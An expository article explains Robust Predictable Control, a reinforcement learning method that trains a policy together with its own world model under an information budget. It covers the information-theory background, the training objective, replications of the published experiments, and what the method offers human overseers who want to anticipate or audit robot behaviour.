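# Self-predictable policies trained with their own world model, and what they offer human oversight

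## Agents, world models and bits: the background

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Usually the reward measures only how well the agent does its task. Some methods add a second reward for keeping to situations that the agent's own learned model of the world predicts well. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained this way is called a self-predictable policy. The best-known of these methods, Robust Predictable Control (RPC), trains the policy and the model together. It comes from Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine's 2021 paper of the same name.

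Self-predictable policies are of interest for human oversight because people may also be able to predict a machine's behaviour if its own model can. Eysenbach and colleagues write that an agent trained to use little information will prefer states whose dynamics are easy to predict, so that its behaviour "will be easier to model". By contrast, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* that a standard agent has no incentive to follow a predictable path, and that many algorithms push it towards random actions because these help it explore. Whether people can predict a self-predictable agent's behaviour depends on what "predict" means here, and defining it requires some terms from reinforcement learning and information theory.

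### An agent in a corridor

A delivery robot carries parcels down a corridor where people also walk. It acts in discrete time steps, perhaps ten a second. At step t, the state sₜ includes the robot's position and speed and the positions of people nearby. The robot takes an action aₜ, such as braking or steering left, and the state changes to sₜ₊₁ with probability p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The robot also receives a reward rₜ, perhaps +1 for delivering a parcel and −10 for a collision. Its policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards. This setup is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

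Real robots rarely have access to the full state. They get an observation, such as a camera image. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives the example of an image with a door in it, which could come from many places in a building, each of which might call for a different action. Eysenbach and colleagues use "state" and "observation" interchangeably. This is harmless in an empty corridor, but less so when a person the robot can't see is about to step out from behind a corner.

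Training aims at the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward of one is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent gains by being quick. We can also treat 1 − γ as the chance that everything ends at the next step. *Reinforcement Learning* shows that, on this reading, an agent with γ = 0.95 that takes ten steps a second looks about two seconds ahead, which is long enough to dodge a trolley but too short to plan a delivery at the far end of the building.

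### What a world model predicts

A world model is a learned function that predicts what comes next from the present situation and an action. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, requires the predictions to depend on the action, so a system that generates plausible videos of corridors qualifies only if its predictions change in the right way when the robot brakes. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, allow the model to predict pixels, objects, learned features or just future rewards, and don't require it to turn its predictions back into a picture.

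Most such models work on a compressed version of what the agent observes. An encoder, written φ(z | s), turns an observation into a representation z, or latent code, which is the agent's internal summary of the scene. For the corridor robot, z might reduce a million pixels to a few numbers that track how much room is left and where the nearest person is heading. The policy chooses actions based on z, so it cannot use anything the encoder discards. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built on this arrangement and on work going back to 1990. They trained a large network to compress and predict a game environment, then trained a much smaller controller to act on the compressed version. They could also train the controller entirely inside the model's simulation and transfer the resulting policy to the actual game.

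Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, distinguishes a trajectory, which comes from the real environment, from a rollout, which is a sequence the model generates. A rollout in which the robot moves smoothly past a visitor is no evidence that the robot would do so on the actual floor.

At each step, the agent can predict its next internal state from the current one and the chosen action, then correct that prediction using its sensors. If the prediction was good, the correction is small. The bitrate is the average number of bits an observation adds beyond what the model had already predicted. An agent that skips the correction and acts on its predictions alone is under open-loop control. Our robot might manage this for a few seconds in an empty corridor, but with people around it would soon need to use its sensors again.

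### Measuring surprise in bits

Information theory measures the surprise of an event by its surprisal, log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the predictor gave to the event. Something with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, and something certain carries none. Entropy is the average surprisal:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

Suppose the robot picks a side at random each time it meets an oncoming person. If it is equally likely to pass on the left or the right, like a fair coin, the entropy is 1 bit per meeting. If it passes on the right nine times in ten, a pass on the right carries 0.15 bits and a pass on the left carries 3.32, so the entropy is their weighted average, 0.47 bits. MacKay calls such a biased coin a "bent coin" in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, and this model is sufficient for most purposes here.

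For a process that runs over time, the relevant quantity is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty per step about the next state given the states before it. A robot that strictly alternates between left and right uses each side half the time, like the fair coin, but its entropy rate is zero because anyone who has followed the sequence can predict the next side with certainty.

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is the drop in entropy that comes from learning X before predicting Y:

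I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

If the fair-coin robot has an indicator lamp that shows the correct side nine times in ten, the lamp is equivalent to MacKay's example of a noisy channel that flips one bit in ten. A passer-by has 1 bit of uncertainty about the side before looking at the lamp and 0.47 bits afterwards, so the lamp carries 0.53 bits about the robot's choice. A perfect lamp would carry the full bit, and one that blinked at random would carry none. Work on agents that economise on information usually applies the same formula to observations and representations, to measure how much of the information from the sensors gets through the encoder.

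The last quantity is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the price of predicting with the wrong probabilities. If events follow the distribution P and somebody predicts them with Q, the divergence is their average extra surprisal:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

If the robot passes on the right nine times in ten and a visitor assumes that either side is equally likely, the visitor's surprisal averages 1 bit per meeting. Someone with the correct odds would average 0.47 bits, so the divergence is 0.53 bits. (This matches the figure for the lamp because mutual information is an average divergence between predictions made with and without the extra evidence.) If instead the robot passes on either side with equal probability and the visitor expects the right nine times in ten, the divergence rises to 0.74 bits. The measure is therefore not symmetric, and in this case misplaced confidence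 adds more surprisal than misplaced doubt. If the visitor were certain that the robot never passes on the left, the divergence would be infinite, because *Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities* (2015) defines it as infinite whenever Q gives zero probability to something that P allows.

### Anticipation and audit

An overseer is a person responsible for anticipating, checking and correcting what the agent does. Anticipation means predicting that the robot will not stop for a patient on crutches, early enough to clear the corridor or take the robot out of service. Audit means examining the records after an incident to establish what the robot did, and ideally why.

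*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that explaining a failure afterwards is no substitute for anticipating it. In its example, a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel to its destination, and the key question is whether anyone could have foreseen the failure. The argument seems right for irreversible harms. It is weaker for slow or repeated faults, where a good audit after the first incident helps people anticipate the second.

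In practice, a robot can also be easy to audit but hard to anticipate, or the reverse. If a robot uses a logged list of random numbers to choose which side to pass on, an investigator can reconstruct each choice exactly, but a person walking towards it still faces a full bit of uncertainty about which side it will take. A robot that always turns right at a certain junction is easy to anticipate, but it may leave no record of why it does so.

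An intermediate case is the "reactive" predictor, which *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes from predictors that run before the system does anything. A reactive predictor checks an output after the system produces it but before anyone uses it, as a chatbot's content filter does. For the corridor robot, it would check a planned path before the wheels turn. Checking a plan is easier than forecasting one, but no human can do it ten times a second.

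An overseer can anticipate how well a self-driving car will perform without forecasting every wheel movement. The same paper describes six imaginary self-driving systems that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One fails mostly on winding roads, so a passenger with a map can predict its failures and avoid those roads. Another's failures fit no simple rule. Of these two, an overseer could use only the first with any confidence. Predictability alone does not make a system good, though, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, and so is a robot that never leaves its charger.

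### Predictable to whom, of what, from what

The statement "this robot is predictable" is incomplete until we specify who is predicting, what they are predicting, and what information they have.

How uncertain an outcome is depends on who is predicting it, because predictors differ in ability. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this into the definition of entropy. They fix a family V of prediction rules that an observer can use, and define the entropy for that observer as the lowest average surprisal that any rule in V achieves. If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary Shannon entropy. If V is smaller, the entropy can only stay the same or go up, so a weaker predictor never faces less uncertainty than a stronger one. Their example is an intercepted message in code, which reveals the opponent's plans to an observer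 with unlimited computing power but almost nothing to anyone else.

Suppose the robot in the corridor chooses sides with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short secret number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks like coin tosses. A model with access to the seed predicts every choice with zero bits of uncertainty. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that without the seed, a strong generator's output looks random to any observer with realistic computing power. So the robot could be entirely predictable to itself while a passer-by without the seed faces one full bit of uncertainty at every meeting.

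The thing to be predicted varies just as much. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call an agent predictable if standard inference algorithms can easily predict its next state from its past states. RPC's model predicts the next representation from the current representation and the chosen action, which a bystander does not know until the robot moves. A ward sister waiting for a parcel may only care whether it arrives by noon. Being predictable in one of these senses does not imply being predictable in the others.

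*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) borrows a distinction from the theory of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not having observed enough, and more observation reduces it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself and remains however long one watches. A first-time visitor can't predict what the alternating robot will do, but a nurse who sees it every day can. Neither of them can predict the fair-coin robot better than chance.

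People are also unreliable judges of how well they can predict. Schuff and colleagues showed 200 participants 20 decisions by a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, asked them to predict its decisions on new sentences, and then asked how predictable it had felt. Explanations of the program's decisions changed how predictable it felt without making the predictions more accurate. When the program included random noise, participants predicted its decisions less accurately but did not feel it was less predictable. A review classifier is very different from a moving robot, but the result is a good reason to test overseers' forecasts as well as ask about their confidence.

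### Three questions about self-predictable policies

Self-predictability means only that the agent's own model, using the agent's own representation, predicts what happens next with little error. People might benefit if the agent keeps those errors low by, for example, driving slowly and staying well away from everyone. They might gain little if the model exploits regularities that no human can see.

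The agent might be able to earn the predictability reward by distorting its model. An encoder that gave the same code to an empty corridor and a crowded one would make the next code trivially easy to predict, but the robot's behaviour would be no easier to predict from outside. The task reward discourages this, since a robot that cannot tell people from floor will run into them. How strongly it does so presumably depends on how much the task needs the missing detail.

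Entropy and bitrate are averages, so they can hide rare exceptions. Suppose the robot passes on the right 999 times in 1,000 and on the left once. The pass on the left carries about 10 bits of surprise for whoever is in the way, but the average over all the meetings is about 0.011 bits, close to the zero for a robot that always passes on the right.

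## How a policy and its model are trained to agree

RPC trains three neural networks together: an encoder φ(z | s), a policy π(a | z) that acts on the encoder's code, and a world model m(z′ | z, a), where the prime marks the next time step. The networks agree when the encoder's code for the next observation matches the model's prediction. Eysenbach and colleagues limit how much information the agent can take from its observations. Both the model and the agreement follow from that limit, so they don't impose the agreement as a separate rule.

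### A budget for the whole sequence

The starting point is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one constraint added:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to I(s₁, s₂, …; z₁, z₂, …) ≤ C

Here C is the number of bits the agent can use per episode, on average. The policy sees only the codes, so limiting the information in the codes also limits the information that reaches the actions.

If we treat 1 − γ as the chance that the episode ends at each step, an episode with γ = 0.99 lasts about 100 steps on average. A budget of 30 bits per episode is then about 0.3 bits per observation, or roughly one answer to an unpredictable yes-or-no question every three steps. This can be enough even for an agent with a camera, because most of what a camera records is irrelevant to the task. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that takes in millions of bits but needs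 only a few bits about the car's position in its lane.

The limit applies to the sequence as a whole, so information repeated from one observation to the next counts only once. Suppose the corridor robot uses a code with two values, "clear" and "blocked". Each is correct half the time, and the corridor switches from one to the other on 2% of steps. Counted separately, the observations give the robot 1 bit each, or 100 bits over 100 steps. But a corridor that was clear a tenth of a second ago is almost certainly still clear. Given the previous code, a new observation adds only 0.14 bits on average, and the whole sequence carries about 15 bits. The robot can therefore use this code under a 20-bit limit if the bits are counted over the whole sequence, but not if each observation is counted separately.

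### From a fixed prior to a forecast

Mutual information is hard to compute. For a single observation and its code, it is

I(s; z) = E[log φ(z | s) − log p(z)]

where p(z) is how often the code occurs across everything the agent might observe, and the logarithms are in base 2. The encoder supplies the first term directly. The second requires an average over every possible observation, which is out of reach for camera images.

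Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, got round this problem for neural networks that classify images. They replaced p(z) with a distribution that is easy to compute, called a prior. If we write the prior as m(z), the result is

E[log φ(z | s) − log m(z)] = I(s; z) + D(p(z)‖m(z))

The divergence on the right is never negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on the mutual information. If the bound stays within the budget, so does the mutual information. The closer the prior is to p(z), the tighter the bound. For example, if the code records which side is taken by the robot that passes on the right nine times in ten, a prior of even odds gives a bound of 1 bit, although the mutual information is only 0.47 bits.

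Alemi and colleagues used a fixed prior, a normal distribution with mean zero and unit variance. Eysenbach and colleagues apply the same step to a whole sequence of codes, and build the prior out of forecasts:

m(z₁, z₂, …) = m(z₁) × m(z₂ | z₁, a₁) × m(z₃ | z₂, a₂) × …

The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so each step contributes its own term to the bound:

E[Σ γᵗ (log φ(zₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) − log m(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ))]

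The discount is there because the agent uses no bits after the episode ends. The first code adds a similar term, but there is nothing to predict it from, so it keeps the fixed normal prior. (Some of the paper's formulas pair the encoder's term for one step with the forecast for the next, apparently through a slip in the indexing. The version here lines them up, as the paper's definition of the reward does.)

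The forecasts come from a neural network, so training can tighten the bound by improving them. In the corridor example, no fixed prior can bring the bound below 1 bit per step, but an accurate forecast brings it down to 0.14. RPC uses its model as the prior in this bound, whereas other methods usually include a model so that the agent can plan with it. The prior becomes a world model because the best prior for the next code is an accurate prediction of that code.

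### Which way the information flows

This sum can be lower than the mutual information between observations and codes when the agent's actions affect what it observes next, although Eysenbach and colleagues present it as an upper bound. For example, an encoder could ignore the camera and toss a coin, and the policy could turn the robot left or right accordingly. The next camera image shows which way the robot turned, so observations and codes share 1 bit per toss. But RPC's sum is zero, because a forecast of even odds matches the coin exactly.

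What the sum does bound is the directed information, which counts only the flow from observations to codes:

Σ I(s₁, …, sₜ; zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

*Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (2026) uses the same formula with control actions in place of codes. Each term then measures how much information the current action provides about the history of states, beyond what past actions already provided. The formula applies to RPC if we count each code and the action that follows it as a single output.

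The two measures obey a conservation law, in which the mutual information between two sequences equals the sum of the directed information in each direction. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) adapts this law from earlier work on communication theory. With feedback, the directed information is strictly smaller than the mutual information. In the coin example, the whole bit flows from the robot to its camera. The correction does not undermine RPC, because the budget is meant to limit what the agent takes from its sensors.

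Control theorists penalised this kind of information before RPC. *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2017) adds a penalty for information flowing from the state to the control actions, and calls the resulting policies "information-frugal". The method most similar to RPC is probably that of Hibbard, Tanaka and Topcu (2021), in *Simultaneous Perception-Action Design via Invariant Finite Belief Sets*. Their agent designs its own sensor as well as its policy, minimising a discounted sum of task losses and new bits, with a fixed weight on each bit. They point out that without this penalty, observing the full state would always be optimal. Their method needs a finite set of states with known transition probabilities, and it calculates the directed information exactly. RPC learns from experience and can work with images, but it only has a bound on the information.

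### The price of a bit and the refund

To train an agent under a budget, RPC turns the limit into a price. The agent gets a modified reward at each step, where λ is the price per bit:

r̃ = r(s, a) + λ[log m(z′ | z, a) − log φ(z′ | s′)]

The first term is the ordinary task reward. The bracket is the information cost with its sign reversed. The encoder's term, log φ(z′ | s′), is high when the new observation determines the code precisely, and this lowers the agent's reward. The model's term, log m(z′ | z, a), is high when the model gave that code a high probability in advance, and this raises the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues call this increase a "refund" on the bits that the agent had already predicted.

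Suppose the new observation shows a person on the left, and the encoder gives the code "left" a probability of 0.99. If the model had given "left" even odds, the penalty is log₂(0.99/0.5), or about 0.99 bits. The penalty falls to 0.14 bits if the model had given it 0.9, and rises to 4.3 bits if the model had given it only 0.05. A confident wrong forecast therefore leads to a much larger penalty than even odds.

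The penalty for a single step is negative when the encoder randomly samples a code to which the model assigned a higher probability than the encoder did. Averaged over the encoder's samples, the penalty is the divergence D(φ(· | s′)‖m(· | z, a)), which is never negative. It is zero only when the encoder's distribution is identical to the model's forecast, meaning that the new observation did not change the distribution over codes.

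RPC's actual codes are lists of 50 numbers by default. For each number, the encoder and the model both output a mean and a standard deviation. If the standard deviations are equal, the penalty rises with the square of the distance between the means. It is 0.72 bits when the means are one standard deviation apart and 2.9 bits when they are two apart.

Eysenbach and colleagues compare the refund to bits-back coding, a compression technique from the 1990s. If the agent had to send its new code to someone who has a copy of the model and knows the last code and action, the message would take −log m(z′ | z, a) bits. The agent picks the code at random from the encoder's distribution, and a receiver who can reconstruct that distribution can also recover the random choice. The choice can therefore carry −log φ(z′ | s′) bits of another message without making the transmission longer. The net length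 is exactly the information cost. In bits-back coding the refund comes from the encoder's randomness, whereas Eysenbach and colleagues attribute it to the forecast, but the difference between the two terms is the same.

What the formula penalizes depends on the prior. If the code is simply the action, and the prior gives every action the same probability, Eysenbach and colleagues show that the formula becomes maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards agents for acting randomly. It then penalizes any departure from randomness. RPC learns its prior, so its formula penalizes only departures from the forecast, not randomness itself. The coin-tossing robot therefore incurs no penalty for its tosses, however unpredictable they are to a passer-by.

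### The training loop

Eysenbach and colleagues built RPC on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains a policy (the actor) alongside a critic. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the return that will follow from an action in a given state. The agent stores its experience in a memory called a replay buffer, where each entry holds an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. Training then repeats five steps:

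1. Draw a batch of entries from the buffer, and use the encoder and the model to compute the information cost of each.
2. Multiply each cost by λ and subtract it from the task reward.
3. Move the critic's estimate Q(s, a) closer to r̃ + γQ(s′, a′), the modified reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step.
4. Adjust the encoder, model and policy together to increase Q(sₜ, aₜ) + λ[log m(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log φ(zₜ | sₜ)].
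5. Raise λ if the average cost is over budget, and lower it if the cost is under budget.

The three networks share one objective in step 4, but it affects them differently. The model appears only in the log m term, so it learns to give high probability to the codes that the encoder produces. The policy affects only Q, so it learns to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values. The encoder affects every term, so it has to keep the details that lead to good actions while moving its codes closer to the model's forecast. In theory, the best encoder reweights that forecast towards codes with a higher expected return.

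The critic learns from the modified reward, so its estimates include future information penalties. These estimates let training change behaviour as well as perception. If pulling out to overtake leads to several seconds of hard-to-predict traffic, the critic learns a lower value for pulling out, and the policy does it less often.

The critic has no information budget and takes the full state as input. Eysenbach and colleagues justify this by arguing that only the policy needs to be compressed and that the agent doesn't use the critic after training. This probably also helps preserve task performance. If the encoder drops a detail that matters, such as a person standing in the way, the critic can still assign a low value to driving on. That estimate then trains the encoder to restore the detail.

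Eysenbach and colleagues stress that the networks share an objective, so an update to one improves it for all of them. A policy trained inside a finished model's simulation, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's work, can learn to exploit the model's mistakes by finding situations where the model wrongly predicts a high reward. RPC instead takes its task rewards from real experience, and the policy loses reward where the model is wrong. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that this consistency between policy and model could help prevent such exploitation in other model-based methods, but they leave the idea to future work.

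RPC takes little compute to train, partly because it learns from single steps, so it doesn't need to run the model forward over long sequences or trace errors back through them. The encoder chooses its code at random, which would normally make it impossible to calculate gradients, the directions in which to adjust the networks. RPC avoids this with a common technique, writing the code as a mean plus a standard deviation multiplied by random noise. The model outputs the expected change in the code instead of the code itself, which makes an unchanging scene easy to predict.

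The penalty weight λ starts at one millionth, so at first the agent learns the task almost as if there were no penalty for using information. In experiments with a similar penalty, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that a large initial weight offset the learning signal and made it hard for the agent to form a good policy. They therefore started with an encoder that added no noise and raised the weight gradually. In RPC, the designer sets a limit on information, in practice an average per observation, and training automatically adjusts λ to meet it.

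After training, the agent needs only the encoder and the policy to act. The model can fill in when an observation is missing, and Eysenbach and colleagues prove some guarantees about how well this works. The encoder processes every camera image in full, even when the bitrate is low.

### Bottlenecks that treat each observation separately

The information bottleneck is older than RPC, and most versions of it don't involve forecasting. The original idea is to learn a representation of a single input that keeps what is relevant to predicting the answer and discards everything else. Alemi and colleagues' version misclassified 1.13% of handwritten digit images, compared with 1.38% for a plain network. When they raised the penalty on retained information so far that the representation held less than log₂(10) bits (about 3.3), errors rose sharply because it could no longer distinguish all ten digits.

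Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) applied the same penalty to reinforcement learning in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*. An agent sees little variety early in training and can easily come to rely on coincidences, so they hoped compression would help it learn more general features. Their penalty compares each code with a fixed normal distribution. It affects how the networks learn to represent an observation, but they don't subtract it from the reward. The agent therefore learns to compress whatever it sees, but has no incentive to seek out situations that are easier to compress.

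Lu and colleagues do include the cost in the reward. So does *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019), which limits how much an agent relies on information about its goal. The paper separates the effect of such a penalty into two parts. One part changes the agent's actions, so that it reaches states where reward is high and it will need little information. The other reduces the information the agent encodes in its present state.

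| Method | Information limited | Each code compared with | Cost included in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igl and colleagues | Observations, one at a time | Fixed normal distribution | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Observations, one at a time | Fixed normal distribution | Yes |
| Goyal and colleagues | The goal, at each step | Fixed normal distribution | Yes |
| Eysenbach and colleagues | The whole sequence of observations | Forecast from the last code and action | Yes |

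Eysenbach and colleagues describe the method of Lu and colleagues as a special case of RPC with the forecast removed. The forecast makes a large difference to which behaviours need few bits. If the robot strictly alternates between left and right and its code records the side, even the best fixed prior requires 1 bit at every meeting, while RPC's model can learn the pattern and reduce that to almost nothing. A fixed prior therefore favours codes that stay close to a typical value, while RPC also allows varied codes as long as each follows predictably from the last. For an overseer, RPC's criterion is closer to what "predictable" usually means, but only if the overseer can learn the pattern too.

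### Overtaking or staying behind

An invented example shows how the price of a bit changes behaviour. A self-driving car catches up with a slow lorry. Overtaking earns a reward of 10 but costs 30 bits, because the car has to keep track of oncoming traffic and the gap ahead. Following the lorry earns 8 and costs 2.5 bits. With a price of λ per bit, the totals are:

- Overtaking: 10 − 30λ
- Following: 8 − 2.5λ

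Overtaking and following score the same when λ = 2/27.5, or about 0.073. Overtaking scores higher when λ is 0.05, by 8.5 to 7.9, and following scores higher when λ is 0.1, by 7.75 to 7.

The agent can reduce its penalty by forecasting better as well as by changing its behaviour. Suppose more training improves the model's predictions of oncoming traffic, so that overtaking uses 12 bits instead of 30. The break-even penalty per bit rises to 0.21, and at a penalty of 0.1 the car goes back to overtaking, which now wins by 8.8 to 7.75. The same reward can therefore produce cautious driving with a weak model and bolder driving with a strong one, even though other drivers may find the car no easier to predict than before. An overseer who relied on the car's caution would need to check it again after each round of training.

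A fixed prior would weaken the incentive to follow. Following a lorry involves many nearly identical observations, and a bottleneck without forecasts counts the bits for each one afresh. If that raised the total to 25 bits for following and 35 for overtaking, the car would keep overtaking until the penalty per bit reached 0.2.

The best policy changes again if the designer limits the average number of bits instead of setting a penalty per bit. Suppose the car can use an average of 10 bits per encounter. Overtaking every time would use 30, and following every time would leave most of the 10 unused. The best solution is to overtake in about 27% of encounters, which uses the full 10 bits on average. If the encounters differed, the car should overtake in those where doing so brings the most reward per bit, such as when the oncoming lane is empty. If they were all alike, it could choose at random,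 and RPC would add no bits for the choice itself because the model receives the action as an input. An oncoming driver, who learns of the action only when the car pulls out, would face about 0.85 bits of uncertainty at each encounter.

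## What the training buys and what it costs

In 2021, Eysenbach and colleagues tested RPC mainly on simulated robots that learn to run and walk. They used four tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments, and two from the DeepMind Control Suite in which the agent sees only camera images. The Gym tasks include Walker (a two-legged figure), HalfCheetah (a runner) and Ant (a four-legged robot). The agents for these tasks used small networks with two layers of 256 units each. In the main experiment, they trained five agents per setting from different random starting points (seeds). Each agent trained for 3 million steps, and its score was its average return over the last 500,000.

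### Reward at a fixed bitrate

The main experiment compared the returns of RPC and three other methods, with every method given the same number of bits per observation. Two were the fixed-prior bottlenecks of Igl and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues. The third was a bottleneck attached to a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next. In theory, such a network could learn to predict its own codes and so do everything RPC does.

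On Walker, with 0.3 bits per observation, RPC achieved a return of 3,562. The recurrent network reached 1,978, and the bottlenecks without memory reached about 530. RPC also did better on almost all the other tasks, especially at low bitrates. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the recurrent network did worse because such networks are hard to train. If so, an explicit forecast is easier to learn, but a better-trained memory might still be able to replace it.

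All of these agents were limited in how many bits they could use, so the comparison shows that RPC uses scarce bits well, but not how much reward is lost to the limit. Eysenbach and colleagues say the main limitation is that policies that use few bits will often earn less reward on the task they trained for, which they think is probably unavoidable. They also warn that limiting information could hamper exploration, because the most informative states may be the hardest to compress.

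### Codes with two active numbers

The information cost has a separate term for each of the 50 numbers in RPC's code, so we can see which ones bring in new information. On HalfCheetah, an uncompressed agent used all 50, while RPC used 10 with a budget of 10 bits per observation and 2 with a budget of 0.3 bits.

The other numbers can still vary if the model predicts them. For example, it might predict a number that tracks the phase of a steady gait. The agent with two active numbers may therefore track more than two things.

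Eysenbach and colleagues also estimated how much each new observation on HalfCheetah changed the expected return, and compared this with the number of bits the agent took from it. The agent took more bits from the more valuable observations.

The codes were also reusable. In another experiment, RPC learned to push an object to random goals with a simulated robot arm, using a code of three numbers. Eysenbach and colleagues then froze the policy and the model, and searched for one or two codes that would solve a new task. Each code produced 75 to 100 steps of behaviour based only on the model's forecasts. This search was much faster than learning from scratch on three new tasks: pressing a button, opening a drawer and pushing an object past a wall. On the wall task, the agent that learned from scratch eventually performed better.

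### Missing observations and hostile changes

An agent that uses little information from its sensors should cope better when they fail. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this by dropping each observation at random, with a probability that ranged from 0 to 1 (fully open-loop control). RPC was limited to 0.1 bits on HalfCheetah and 3 bits on Walker, and it replaced each missing observation with its model's prediction. The main comparison was with standard agents that filled the gaps using a separately trained model. No agent was trained with missing observations. All of them performed about equally well when they received every observation, but RPC got more reward when a large fraction was missing. Since the standard agents also had models, RPC's advantage presumably comes from compressing the policy and training it together with its model.

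The paper also proves a guarantee for this situation. If C is the information budget for an episode and R_max is the highest possible return, then

return without observations ≥ return with observations − R_max √(C/2)

Once C reaches 2, the theorem permits a loss as large as the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. With γ = 0.99, C stays below 2 only if the average cost per step is below 0.02. The budgets in the experiment were well above that, so the theorem does not explain the results.

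The next tests were deliberate attacks on Ant. In one, an adversary nudged the robot's actual state in the direction that would hurt the policy most. In the other, it corrupted every observation but left the robot's state unchanged. Compressed policies were more robust to both. Under attack, Ants that used 3 bits or more flipped over, while those that used fewer stayed upright. The uncompressed Ant was most vulnerable just before its feet left the ground, because its last push determines its path through the air.

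Compressed policies also coped better when Ant's body became heavier or its footing more slippery. Policies with a budget of 0.3 bits were more robust than those with 3 bits but performed worse. The changes in weight and grip were much larger than in earlier work, because standard agents could already handle smaller ones. An overseer who expects only slight wear or a little extra load might therefore see no benefit.

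### Re-runs with more seeds

*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) used RPC as a baseline for a new method. It also tested plain soft actor-critic, the algorithm underneath RPC, which has no penalty for using information. Comparing the two shows how much performance RPC loses, which the 2021 experiment did not measure. The researchers trained 20 seeds per task for 1 million steps, and tested RPC both in its original code and in a new version that shares its code base with the plain agent. The H1 Walk task uses a simulation of Unitree's humanoid robot. The table gives average scores with 90% confidence intervals.

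| Task | Action dimensions | Plain soft actor-critic | RPC, new version | RPC, original code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 6 | 962 ± 7 | 940 ± 21 | 951 ± 2 |
| Cheetah Run | 6 | 811 ± 36 | 772 ± 57 | 636 ± 10 |
| Hopper Stand | 4 | 683 ± 114 | 568 ± 96 | 476 ± 101 |
| Quadruped Walk | 12 | 738 ± 93 | 842 ± 77 | 598 ± 108 |
| H1 Walk | 19 | 85 ± 17 | 26 ± 5 | 34 ± 12 |
| Humanoid Walk | 21 | 317 ± 93 | 53 ± 48 | 2 ± 1 |

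RPC scored almost as well as the plain agent on Walker Walk. On Humanoid Walk, the new version scored about a sixth as high as the plain agent, and the original code failed completely. RPC beat the plain agent only in the new version on Quadruped Walk, where the two agents' intervals overlap, so the gain could be chance. The two versions of RPC scored very differently on several tasks, which suggests that details of the code matter a good deal.

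The re-runs have weaknesses. You et al. tuned the penalty weight of their own method but report no such search for RPC. They also don't report RPC's bit budget, so we can't tell from the scores how much each bit improves performance, and they trained for a third as long as the 2021 experiments. Still, with 20 seeds per task, bad luck is unlikely to explain the failures on humanoids.

Their own method penalises actions that a learned model fails to predict, but doesn't limit the information the policy takes from its sensors. It scored 479 on Humanoid Walk and 137 on H1 Walk, and beat the plain agent on all six tasks. A mild preference for predictable actions therefore did not reduce reward here, and the limit on information is the more likely cause of the lost reward. You et al. draw the same conclusion.

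Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested RPC on three Gym tasks, with five agents per setting and known bit budgets. On Ant, the return rose from 2,085 with 2 bits to 5,640 with 5 bits, close to the best competing method's 6,173. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, RPC roughly matched the best competing method with either budget. On HalfCheetah, RPC reached only 5,105 with 2 bits and 6,004 with 5 bits, while the competing methods all scored around 11,000.

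The HalfCheetah result is odd, because in 2021 RPC kept up with standard agents on that task with 0.1 bits. The results probably differ because Jarne Ornia and colleagues replaced the encoder with one that passes the state through unchanged, so that the model would predict states instead of codes. With that encoder, the agent can't discard details of the state and can save bits only by changing its behaviour, so the budget probably hurts its performance much more.

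### Robust compared with what?

You and colleagues also repeated some of the robustness tests across their six tasks. When they halved the robots' mass, RPC kept 73.7% of its normal score and plain soft actor-critic kept 69.7%. With the strongest observation noise, RPC kept 79.9% and plain soft actor-critic kept 77.7%. RPC's advantage is small, and it starts from a lower score. With moderate observation noise, RPC averaged 0.57 on a scale where 1 is the best method's score, and plain soft actor-critic averaged 0.72. Plain soft actor-critic would therefore be the better choice for a noisy environment, even though noise affects it slightly more.

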